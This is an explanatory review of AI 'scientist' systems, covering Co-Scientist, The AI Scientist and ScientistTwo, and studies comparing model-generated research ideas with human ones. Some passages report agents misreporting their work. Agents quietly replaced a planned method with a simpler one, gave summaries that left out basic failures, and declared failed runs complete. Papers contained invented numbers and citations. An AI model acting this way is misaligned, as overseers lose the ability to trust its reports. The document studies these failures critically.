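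Two of the four model judges came from OpenAI, and both preferred Co-Scientist, so the result doesn't depend entirely on Gemini's preferences. But language models are trained on much of the same text and may favor the same kinds of answer.

A stronger test would run experiments on hypotheses from the top, middle and bottom of a finished ranking. If the top group did no better than the bottom group, the tournament would be adding nothing. The published laboratory tests don't allow this comparison, because experts chose the candidates from near the top of the list. In one encouraging case, the system's top-ranked hypothesis about how certain genes spread between bacteria matched a finding that researchers had made but not yet published.

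### The AI Scientist's archive

Sakana AI's The AI Scientist keeps a growing list of research directions instead of running a tournament. Yamada and colleagues call this list an archive, a term from evolutionary computation for a collection of different solutions that a program keeps, rather than only the best one. An archive suits a system that is looking for several things to try, but a system that has to give a scientist a short list is better served by a tournament.

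The system searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and removes ideas that closely match existing work. It tests the remaining ideas by running them as code, so it can try a mediocre one without losing much time. Co-Scientist's hypotheses may take months of laboratory work to test, so it is worth using a lot of computing time to choose between them first.

The archive method's search for similar papers does not measure whether an idea is good, so a pointless experiment will pass if nobody has run it. Yamada and colleagues list naive and underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures.

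### What a novelty search misses

A language model needs a search tool to judge novelty. In a test in the *Nature* paper, Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist's reflection agent score the novelty of ideas that were already in the literature and so deserved low scores. The agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

This is a large improvement, but the test covers the easy case, where every idea has already been published and there is something to find. The average also doesn't show how many old ideas still got a high score, and a novelty check that lets through one old idea in ten would be a problem for a system that produces thousands of ideas.

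Searches are likely to miss earlier work that uses different words. For example, a forecaster might want to add soil moisture readings to her temperature model. If hydrologists had tried the same thing ten years ago and called it "antecedent wetness", a search for soil moisture and forecasting might not find their paper, though an expert who knew both fields would recognise the idea immediately.

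These systems also can't read some of the literature. Gottweis and colleagues say Co-Scientist may miss important earlier work behind paywalls, because it relies on open-access papers, and that it has little access to negative results. If laboratories have tried an idea, seen it fail and published nothing, the idea looks new to the system, and a scientist who tests it may repeat the failure. Gusev and Bernal Neira don't yet know how much of their swarms' output is new, and they ask what "new" should mean when agents can't read part of the literature.

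Novelty is also a matter of degree. For example, Co-Scientist proposed treating a type of leukaemia with KIRA6, a compound that blocks the protein IRE1α. When the system reviewed this idea, it found that researchers had already studied the protein in this leukaemia but had not tried the compound, and it rated the novelty as moderate. That rating seems fair, and it is more useful to a scientist than a yes or no. A strict filter that only keeps or discards ideas would also discard sensible next steps from published work.

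The AI Scientist searches the literature again when it writes its paper, comparing its findings with related work over 20 rounds. It has already run the experiments by then, so finding a closely matching earlier study would not save that effort.

### What the scientist still does

In Co-Scientist's leukaemia study, an expert clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal, and the final review and selection took about three hours. Gottweis and colleagues report similar times for the other two studies. During a run, scientists can change the goal, review hypotheses or enter their own. The system ranks the scientists' hypotheses alongside its own and can combine the two.

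Those few hours include most of the decisions that make up a research agenda. The scientist chooses the problem, can change the criteria, picks which hypotheses to test and decides what to do with the results. Co-Scientist writes and ranks the hypotheses, and the ranking affects her choice because she may read only the top of a long list. The system's help is therefore limited, and Google's team describes it in similar terms. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin, whose papers *Nature* published on the same day, both say a scientist would always be in the loop.

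Google announced on 19 May 2026 that individual researchers could register for Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool built on Co-Scientist, and that it planned to let them in gradually. Companies including Daiichi Sankyo and Bayer Crop Science, along with US national laboratories, were already using a version in private preview. Google executives Kohli and Matias promise "absolute rigor" in *Gemini for Science*, with claims that the system has verified and linked to citations. A citation can support the facts behind a hypothesis, but it can't show that the hypothesis is true. Google DeepMind says that users are responsible for any decisions they make with the output.

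Google has not released the full source code, citing safety, the computing power required and the code's dependence on internal infrastructure. But it has published the prompts and detailed pseudocode. Other groups could use these to rebuild the tournament with a different model and test whether the tournament's ratings predict which hypotheses survive an experiment.

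## Whether model-generated research ideas hold up when people carry them out

Co-Scientist's ratings come from models that read descriptions of hypotheses, but a good description doesn't always lead to a good result. A group at Stanford University tested the connection. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had experts compare a language model's ideas with those of researchers. The group then paid other researchers to carry out 43 of the ideas and had a panel review the results. Reviewers preferred the model's ideas when they read the descriptions, but that preference disappeared once the ideas had been carried out.

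### Comparing the ideas on paper

The study covered natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means improving a language model's results by changing the text it receives. Prompting projects need little computing power, so a single researcher can carry one out within a few months. Si and colleagues chose seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilingual models, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty.

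Forty-nine recruited researchers, most of them PhD students, each wrote one idea within ten days. Each writer received $300, and the five whose ideas scored best received another $1,000. Writers picked their own topics and the system supplied an idea on each one, so neither side could gain by choosing a more fashionable subject.

The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. For each topic, the model searched Semantic Scholar for up to 120 papers and scored them for relevance. It then wrote 4,000 short "seed" ideas. Each prompt contained six example ideas, the titles and abstracts of ten of the best-scoring papers, and the titles of all the ideas so far, which the model was told not to repeat. A program discarded ideas too similar to earlier ones, leaving about 200 per topic. The model expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament.

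Reviewers saw three groups of 49 ideas. The first came from the human writers, and the second from the top of the system's ranking. For the third, Si read the system's proposals and picked the best himself. Only 17 ideas appear in both the second and third groups, so Si and the model often disagreed about which were best.

Differences in presentation could have revealed whether a person or the model wrote a proposal, so every proposal followed a template that included a problem statement, a method, an experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model also rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. The proposals still differed in length, with human ones averaging about 900 words and the model's nearly 1,200.

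The 79 reviewers, most of whom had reviewed for major AI conferences or journals, scored each idea from 1 to 10 without knowing its source. They wrote 298 reviews and spent about half an hour on each.

| Measure | Human ideas | Model ideas, ranked by the model | Model ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
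| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Si and colleagues tested the differences between model and human ideas in three ways. They counted every review separately, then averaged the reviews of each idea, then compared the scores each reviewer gave to the two kinds of idea, which allows for some reviewers being more generous than others. Model ideas were significantly more novel in all three tests, and significantly more exciting in the first and third. They scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference was not significant in any test, so the study doesn't show whether they were harder to carry out.

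The lead in novelty is real but modest. On the follow-up's review form, which closely matches this one, a 5 means an idea differs only incrementally from existing work, and a 6 means it is probably original enough for a new paper. Two of the three authors had expected no difference.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared the system's best few proposals out of thousands with typical ideas that junior researchers had spent five or six hours on.

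The reviewers also agreed only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves put the idea in the same group, top or bottom. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 71.9% for ICLR 2024 papers about language models, whose reviewers could see experimental results. Claude scored 53.3%, lower than the experts, and The AI Scientist's reviewing component scored 43.3%.

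At this stage, overall scores closely followed scores for excitement and novelty but had almost no correlation with feasibility scores (0.10, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In written comments, reviewers noted practical problems in the model's ideas, such as vague methods, unsuitable datasets and missing comparisons with existing techniques. One proposal called for further training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, even though the instructions had asked for feasible projects. Reviewers described the human ideas as better grounded but often incremental.

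### Thousands of ideas, few of them different

The system was meant to generate far more ideas than any person could and keep the best. This works only if later ideas differ from earlier ones, and most did not. As the model wrote more, the share of new ideas in each batch fell, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off at about 200 per topic, even though the prompt listed earlier titles.

Si and colleagues conclude that generating more ideas with the same system would mostly add duplicates. This is a problem for a research agenda, which needs more than one good question. A list with many duplicates offers fewer directions than its length suggests.

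### Carrying out 43 of the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) preregistered their design and hypotheses and recruited researchers to turn the ideas into finished projects. Participants named their preferred topics, and the organisers randomly assigned each person a human or model idea from those topics without revealing its source. Random assignment kept participants from choosing the more promising ideas.

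Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. The organisers paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, covered computing costs and let participants keep the project. Participants spent 103 hours on average.

One participant received a human idea for making a language model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. The proposal used four copies of a model, one to decide whether a question touches the forbidden subject, one to answer harmless questions, one to deflect the others, and one to check each answer before the user sees it. In the participant's tests, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 61.3%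 to 58.4%. Reviewers gave the project an average of 5.3 out of 10.

Of the 66 people who began, 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with model ideas. Si and colleagues say that all but one of the rest left for personal reasons. In the exception, the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent part of the method, and the organisers ended the project. Excluding that project makes the source of its idea look slightly better. Losing a third of the participants also weakens the random assignment, since people may more readily find personal reasons to leave when a project is going badly.

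A panel of 58 reviewers then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares their scores with those the same ideas received before they were carried out. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores, so some are 0.01 higher or lower than subtracting the rounded scores would give.

| Measure | Model ideas, before and after | Change | Human ideas, before and after | Change | Difference between the changes |
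|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 1.35 |

The last column gives the main result. Model ideas lost 1.98 points on the overall score after execution and human ideas lost 0.63, a difference of 1.35 points. Si and colleagues call the loss after execution the ideation-execution gap. Model ideas lost significantly more than human ideas on all four measures, with p-values (the probability that chance would produce a difference at least that large) between 0.001 and 0.025.

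On average, projects from human ideas and projects from model ideas both scored too low to be accepted at a major AI conference. On the overall scale, a 4 means "OK but not good enough" for such a conference, and a 3 is a clear rejection. Individual scores in the two groups overlapped a lot. Among eight randomly chosen projects that Si and colleagues published in full, the three from human ideas scored between 3.0 and 5.3, and the five from model ideas between 2.3 and 5.0.

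### Why the larger drop is better evidence than the final lead

Human ideas finished with higher scores on all four measures, but the evidence for this lead is mixed. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the lead was significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but not for novelty. That test treats the four or five reviews of each paper as independent, although a poor paper will get low scores from most of its reviewers. When they averaged the reviews for each of the 43 projects, none of the differences was significant. For excitement and the overall score, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six if human and AI ideas were equally good. The final scores are therefore compatible with a small human advantage or with none.

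The difference between the drops in score remains significant with the same 43 data points. Si and colleagues explain that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the large differences in quality between ideas. This helps only if ideas that score well before execution also tend to score well afterwards, but the correlations between the two sets of scores were close to zero for most measures. For model ideas, the correlation for excitement was −0.32, so more exciting proposals tended to become less exciting papers, although with only 24 ideas this could easily be chance.

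A simpler explanation is that the difference between the drops is the sum of two gaps. For excitement, the model ideas led by 1.25 points before execution and the human ideas led by 0.59 afterwards, which adds up to 1.84. Most of that total comes from the model ideas' initial lead, which was significant by itself. If the two groups had scored the same after execution, the model ideas would still have dropped 1.25 points more than the human ones.

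The study is therefore strong evidence that reviewers overrated the model's ideas on paper relative to the human ones, but much weaker evidence that human ideas lead to better research.

Chance in the initial scores may also have made the drop look larger. The 24 model ideas that participants carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two groups of model ideas in the 2024 study averaged 5.48 and 5.57. Reviewers agreed so little that some of the high scores were probably due to luck, and a second panel would tend to score those ideas lower even if nothing else had changed. The 19 human ideas, however, had started slightly below their group's average.

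A rough correction is to use the 2024 group averages as the starting points. The drop in effectiveness for the model's ideas then shrinks from 1.88 to about 1.4, the drop for human ideas grows from 0.05 to about 0.3, and the difference between the two drops falls from 1.83 to between 1.0 and 1.1. A gap remains, but luck may account for a substantial part of the original one.

The weak correlations also matter for Fujimura's agents and Co-Scientist, which rank their ideas mostly from written descriptions. If experts reading a careful proposal can barely predict how the project will turn out, a model reading the same proposal probably can't do much better. Ranking can still remove obviously bad ideas, but the execution study gives little reason to trust the order of the plausible ones.

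### Rival explanations for the gap

The researchers who carried out the model's ideas do not seem to have been weaker than those who carried out human ones. They had written about as many papers on average (14.3 against 15.3), had more citations and were more familiar with their topic. They spent less time on their projects (94 hours against 113), but reviewers gave the two groups identical average scores for code quality and nearly identical ones for how faithfully each paper followed the original idea (6.42 for model ideas and 6.48 for human ones). The shorter hours could also be a result of the weaker ideas, since a project may take less time when its idea leads nowhere.

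Participants might instead have damaged the model's ideas by changing them. They made about three changes per project in both groups, and Si and colleagues checked that every change concerned experimental details. Some changes fixed errors. One model idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and another relied on datasets that lacked the social information it needed.

In six projects, all based on model ideas, participants replaced planned evaluations by experts or native speakers with automatic scoring because recruiting people would have cost too much. This could have hurt the projects' scores. Reviewers of one proposal, about adapting a model's answers to different cultures, had been excited by its use of native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticised their absence. When Si and colleagues removed all six projects, the differences between the score drops for model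 and human ideas grew slightly and stayed significant. The substitutions also point to a weakness in the model ideas, since the instructions had asked for ideas that a researcher could carry out within three months.

Reviewers also clearly applied different standards to proposals and finished papers. When reading proposals, many assumed that the method would work. One wrote of a model-generated idea that the work would be worth publishing "if the experiments show significant improvements". Once they had results, reviewers scored the actual improvements and also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and unsuitable measures of success, which almost nobody had mentioned at the proposal stage.

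The tougher standards applied to both groups, which may explain why human ideas lost 0.63 points overall. They can explain the larger loss among model ideas only if those ideas had more weaknesses that a proposal could hide, and Si and colleagues think they did. This fits the reviewers' earlier comments that the model's ideas were vague about methods and made unrealistic assumptions.

The fall in novelty is harder to explain this way. Participants couldn't change the method, and human ideas kept almost exactly the same novelty score, but model ideas lost a full point. Some of the model ideas' novelty may have come from the wording of the proposals and faded once someone wrote the method up as an ordinary paper.

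### Borrowed ideas in new words

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research documents copied existing work and to look for the source. Reviewers in the 2024 study had no reason to suspect copying when they scored novelty.

The experts examined 50 documents. They chose 36 of them from new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated on 12 topics, using the Stanford group's code with fewer seed ideas. The other 14 were published examples, four from the 2024 study and ten papers by The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 means that every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers, and a 4 means that a large part of it mixes two or three earlier methods without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors to confirm each score of 4 or 5, and lowered it if the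 authors disagreed.

Authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. Counting six more cases whose authors could not be reached would raise the share to 36%. The confirmed cases consist of two of the four examples from the 2024 study, three of The AI Scientist's ten papers, and seven of the 36 new proposals (19%).

"Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of the 2024 study's example proposals, was about estimating how confident a language model should be in its answers. The study's reviewers gave it an average overall score of 6, just above the bar for a major conference. An expert later found that its steps matched those of a 2023 paper one for one. The proposal's "resonance graph", for example, corresponds to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table recording how similar each pair of answers is. The 2023 paper's authors agreed that it was the same method. Gupta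 and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. A less dramatic explanation is that it picked up the method in training and reproduced it in new vocabulary, and no step in the process linked the proposal to the paper.

Automatic checks did little to prevent such copying. The Stanford system compared each proposal with similar papers from Semantic Scholar and discarded only about 1% of the proposals. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had a model write 480 proposals that deliberately copied known papers. Models given both the proposal and its source recognised the copying about 89% of the time, but they often failed to find the source themselves. When they had to search for it through Semantic Scholar, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenScholar, a literature search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker,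 caught none of the 36 proposals the researchers gave them.

The study has no human comparison group, so the 24% can't show that models borrow more than people do. Experts told to look for copying in PhD students' proposals would probably find some too. Telling the experts to presume plagiarism may also have pushed scores up. In four cases, the source papers' authors lowered a score by two points or more, and the published figures include those corrections. The study does show that novelty scores can be badly wrong when reviewers aren't looking for a source, and the 2024 result that put model ideas ahead rests on such scores.

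### Model ideas tend to join things together

A system that pursues an agenda needs many ideas, so it matters whether they differ in kind. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared 11,683 ideas from published papers with ideas that nine newer models wrote from the same starting point. The papers came from three leading machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*.

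For each paper, the researchers used a language model to extract the main idea and identify four to eight earlier studies that had probably led to it. Each of the nine models read the titles and abstracts of those studies and proposed its own idea. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled every idea by the kind of gap it addresses and the kind of contribution it makes, with seven possible labels for each. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 150 papers and agreed closely with the model.

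The human and model ideas differed most in how often they were motivated by "bridging", or connecting two separate lines of work. Bridging motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis, where the contribution is to combine or unify existing approaches, accounted for 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

If the forecaster from the first section had one set of papers on soil moisture and another on temperature, a bridging idea would combine the two in a single model. She might instead replace one component of the existing model that fails after rain. Chen and colleagues found that replacing something was the main move in 9.1% of human ideas but only 0.9% of ideas from the two AI models they analysed in more detail. "Integrate" was the main move in 2.4% of human ideas and 34.2% of those models' ideas.

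Many of the models' ideas looked fine individually. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, and flagged only 0.1% as superficial combinations. Yet even Sonnet 4.6 had far more bridging ideas than the human researchers did. This pattern appears only in a large collection, so a reviewer who reads one proposal at a time can't see it.

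More reasoning widened the gap between the models' ideas and human ones. When Chen and colleagues turned on "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, the share of bridging ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers didn't bring either model closer to the human pattern. Two different models given the same papers produced ideas more similar to each other's than to the human idea, so running several models may add less variety than one would hope.

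The task itself may favour bridging, because the prompt gives a model several papers and asks it to find gaps across them. Chen and colleagues tried other prompts and got similar results, but all the prompts shared this basic setup. The human researchers also had more to work with than a handful of abstracts, including their own failed experiments and comments from colleagues.

The human ideas had also been through a whole project before anyone labelled them. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one its authors started with, because results and further reading change it. The comparison is therefore between a model's first attempt and the final version of a human idea. A researcher's first idea might also be to combine two papers, and she might arrive at something narrower only after the combination fails.

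### What a repeat with newer models would have to test

Si and colleagues used one 2024 model, and much stronger ones have appeared since. No published study seems to have repeated the execution experiment with 2026 models and human researchers.

In the study closest to this question, *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with papers published in those areas in 2026. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely took the same approaches. They matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another.

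Agreement with other researchers is a poor measure of quality, since an idea that nobody else pursued might be the best one. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked 11 reviewers to score 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without telling them which was which. On a 0-to-100 scale, the proposals scored only 4 points lower than the papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success. The gap in expected success was largest, at 26 points, for proposals with no counterpart among the papers, so most of these probably weren't opportunities that human researchers had overlooked.

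These results are consistent with the execution study but don't replace it, because nobody carried out the proposals, and the papers they competed against described finished, published work by people. Reviewers labelled the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, and the papers in 39%, so they often knew or guessed what they were reading. The six models included small ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but not the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Proposals from one of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower for feasibility and expected success.

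*Ideation Arena* (2026) had active researchers make more than 6,000 blind comparisons between model-written ideas. When 14 models also judged ideas, their preferences differed from the experts', most of all on feasibility. The comparisons rank models against one another and don't include execution, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed. The results do suggest that having a newer model judge ideas is not yet a substitute for carrying them out.

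A repeat would also need to cover research other than prompting. A prompting project takes about a hundred hours and usually ends in a benchmark score, whereas biology needs laboratory work and theoretical fields may have no experiment to run. Model ideas could do better in fields where combining two literatures often leads to discoveries, or worse where success depends on practical knowledge that researchers seldom write down. Si and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to other kinds of research.

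Participants in Si's study could not change the method. This made the comparison fair but unlike ordinary research, in which people normally revise an idea after a first experiment fails. The study therefore measured the quality of first ideas. It can't show how well a model would revise them, which matters more for a research agenda. A repeat could let half of the participants revise freely and record whether human or model ideas improved more.

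Human labour also limited the number of ideas. Each project took a hundred hours, so the Stanford group could carry out only 43, and the average quality of an idea mattered a great deal. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a less labour-intensive approach, in which models carry out their own ideas in code. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each produced 50 ideas and tried to run them, and each model's best result beat the original baseline. The best of 50 is a much easier standard to meet than the average of 24, and picking the best requires an executable metric that captures what the researchers care about.

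## How systems run experiments in code

In the Stanford execution study, people spent about a hundred hours turning each idea into code and results. AI scientist systems for machine learning do this work themselves because the experiments need only a computer. The main difficulty is that a program can run without errors and still fail to test the idea.

### Editing a template

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist started from a code template that a person supplied. The system planned experiments for its idea, edited the program to run them one after another, and took notes on each result in the style of a laboratory journal. For the forecaster from the first section, the template would be her existing temperature model and the script that computes its error. The system might add the soil moisture readings, then try a different averaging period, then test dry regions separately. The system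 followed a single line of work, so a bad early edit could spoil the experiments built on it.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested this version independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They had to supply a research goal, a training program and a plotting script in the system's own format, and two seed ideas, though they had assumed a prompt would be enough to start it. Their topic was reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. A third-year computer science student set everything up, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model and a simple algorithm trained on film ratings.

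Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Some of the others gave misleading results. One was meant to save energy, but the system reported better accuracy from a version that used more computing power. The system's novelty check also labeled well-known techniques as new, including micro-batching (updating a model on small groups of examples).

Each round of edits made the code only 8% longer on average, which Beel and colleagues interpreted as a sign of limited adaptability. Length is a crude measure, since one changed line can matter more than a hundred new ones, but the small increase suggests that the experiments stayed close to the template. The papers cited a median of five sources, and only 5 of the 34 citations were from 2020 or later. Several papers contained invented numbers, and some had placeholder text instead of conclusions.

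The group compared the quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but was impressed that a complete paper cost $6 to $15 and took 3.5 hours of human time. The test covered one topic, one small template and one model from May 2024, so the failure rate is weak evidence about other set-ups. The list of things that people had to supply probably applies more widely.

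### Searching a tree of attempts

The AI Scientist-v2 (2025) writes its own starting program. Without a working template, it needs more attempts and a way to choose among them, so it arranges the attempts in a tree. Each node is one version of the experiment, with its code and either its results or its error message. A new node is a modified copy of an existing one.

The search has four stages:

1. The system gets a basic version of the experiment to work.
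2. It tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that somebody has to fix before training starts.
3. It carries out the experiments in its research plan.
4. It runs ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time to show what each part contributes.

The best version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. Yamada and colleagues call the third stage "research agenda execution", but the agenda is the list of experiments for a single idea.

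Within a stage, the software runs the code in each new node. If the code crashes, the software marks the node as buggy and saves the error message in it. The search divides its effort between repairing buggy nodes and extending working ones. A language model repairs a buggy node by reading the error and writing a corrected copy, and the search abandons a branch after a fixed number of failed repairs. A language model also chooses which working nodes to extend by comparing their measured results, how their training progressed and the quality of their plots. This is a best-first search, meaning that it extends the most promising version first.

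Suppose the forecaster's system writes three first versions. The first crashes because the moisture and temperature files use different date formats. The second runs but has a very large error. The third runs and does slightly better than a model without moisture readings. The search would probably extend the third version, fix the dates in the first, and leave the second alone unless the other two failed.

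Picking the best of many attempts in a search like this favours lucky ones. If 20 versions of the forecasting model are equally good, and their measured errors differ only by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02 degrees, the best one will typically look almost 0.04 degrees better than the average. Rerunning the chosen version with new random starting values, or testing it on data that played no part in the choice, corrects for this.

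### What more attempts buy

Yamada and colleagues found that papers scored higher when the system could explore more nodes. Among models released between 2023 and 2025, newer ones also produced higher-scoring papers, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Each score was an average over only three or six papers, and all the scores came from the Automated Reviewer, the team's own program for grading papers. The trend is clear, but the evidence for it depends on how accurately that program grades research.

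Common failures reported for AI scientist systems include naive or underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea, weak methods, errors in the experiments, duplicated figures and invented citations.

Searching more nodes might not fix a wrong implementation, because the search favours code that runs and produces good results, and a program can do both while testing something other than the stated idea. If the forecaster's system accidentally let the model see the next day's temperature, that version would score higher than correct ones. People checked the code for such errors before any paper went to the workshop.

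### Four attempts and where they broke down

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested how far models could go with little scaffolding. They used six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one each for generating ideas, writing hypotheses, planning experiments, evaluating results, revising, and outlining the paper. The agents formed ideas by combining pairs of published papers, and Trehan and Chopra contacted those papers' authors before choosing four ideas to pursue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments.

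| Idea | Outcome | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | Failed while writing and running the code | The agent wrote a skeleton instead of the full method and kept returning to an outdated Hanabi library |
| Planning ahead with a learned model of an unpredictable environment | Failed at evaluation | The agent replaced the planning method with a simpler one, and the test was too easy to show a difference |
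| Training a model of an environment to match what a vision model perceives, not the exact pixels | Failed at evaluation | The plan assumed a fixed dataset, but the method it built on learns by acting, and an error in the baseline led to one simplification after another |
| Detecting jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety rules, by how much its answers vary | Finished, with a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025 | Unusable output went unnoticed until a person stepped in |

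The planning idea shows how an experiment can drift from its hypothesis. The new method searched through possible future actions, and the whole search had to be part of training. The agent's planning code handled one situation at a time, but its training code fed in many at once. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of its steps, and the computing service's time limits kept cutting it off. Claude Code dropped the search instead of repairing the mismatch, and switched to a standard method that ran much faster.

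The evaluation agent noticed that the method's name no longer matched what the code did. The experiment also tested the method on FrozenLake, a small game about crossing ice without falling through. Both the new method and the baseline avoided every catastrophe, so their scores could not show which was better. The experiment used only one random seed.

Some errors came from what the models had seen in training. In the Hanabi project, the instructions named an up-to-date library, but the agent reverted to an older, better-known one that is no longer maintained. When an unrelated error appeared, the agent attributed it to the newer library and switched back again. Trehan and Chopra saw the same habit with dataset formats and the commands for the computing service. This habit causes problems in research because new work often depends on unusual tools.

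Agents also lost track of earlier decisions. They made up settings instead of using the ones in the plan, and they had forgotten the original motivation by the time they wrote the paper. Keeping the settings in one file and writing a log after each session helped, although the growing number of files then became a new problem.

The agents were also too ready to report success. The evaluation agent relied on the coding agent's summaries, which described good signs and left out basic failures. In one project, agents went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95% below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless. Trehan and Chopra recommend that evaluators read the raw logs.

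They rated the design, execution and writing of the successful paper as at least 95% the work of AI. This fairly describes who typed the code and text, but people made several of the decisions that matter for a research agenda. They chose the final ideas and ended most of the failed experiments themselves instead of letting the revision agent decide what to do next. They also edited the paper with Claude Code in two rounds, one to tone down its claims.

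The successful paper found that a plausible way of detecting jailbreaks breaks down. The AI Scientist's best-scoring workshop paper also reported a negative result. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but negative results from machine-run experiments need particular care, because a bug can also make a good method fail. The conference audited the code for the jailbreak paper.

The study covered four ideas, each implemented once, and the two researchers identified the failure patterns by observation, without counting them. It therefore shows how such projects can go wrong, but not how often.

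### Claims that nobody tested

Two larger studies from 2026, both summarised by Gusev and Bernal Neira, suggest that these problems are common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues examined reasoning traces, the records of what agents write as they work. About half contained claims that the agent never tested, and agents rarely changed their conclusions when the evidence went against them.

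This second finding matters more for a research agenda, because a contrary result that an agent ignores can't change its next question.

Liangcai Su and colleagues tested agents on 97 complete scientific workflows in *FrontierChallenge*, and the best configurations finished 20. They also ran ten models from different developers in Claude Code, and in three quarters of the failed runs, the agent's last message said that the work was complete.

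A false completion message does limited damage if a person reads the results. In a longer automated process, the next step may start as soon as the message arrives, and every later experiment then builds on one that failed. It is safer to have a separate program or agent check the output files and decide whether the step is finished.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a run in which a check of this kind worked. The system could pick any unsolved problem in mathematics, theoretical computer science or quantum information, as long as a program could check the current record, which the system then had to beat. Nobody intervened during the run, which took 1 hour 42 minutes and cost $9.86. The search appeared to beat a record of 215 for a type of mathematical code. An audit step then found that the better code was already public, so the system did not claim a discovery.

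The run produced nothing new, but its final report was accurate. People had built the audit into the scaffold, so the system had to look for earlier results before announcing a record. The two larger studies used models older than the best ones available by September 2026, and newer models may have lower error rates.

### ScientistTwo

Google's ScientistTwo has the most elaborate system of checks of those described here. After listing the weaknesses of a published method and generating ideas to address them, it puts each idea through a fixed sequence of tests:

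1. A coding agent reproduces the published method on a small part of the benchmark data, then changes the code to implement the new idea.
2. A critic agent compares the two results. It discards an idea that does much worse, approves one that consistently does better, and sends a promising one back for tuning. An idea that is still not good enough after a set number of rounds is also discarded by the system.
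3. The surviving ideas run on the full benchmark, where they have to beat the result in the original paper.
4. Another agent studies the successes and failures so far and writes improved ideas, which go through the same tests. Some untested early ideas join them, so that the search doesn't narrow too soon.
5. The system picks the best idea and runs ablations. If a part turns out to be useless or harmful, it revises the method and keeps the revision only if the results improve.

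It then writes a paper and submits it to a simulated reviewer, whose criticisms can lead to more experiments.

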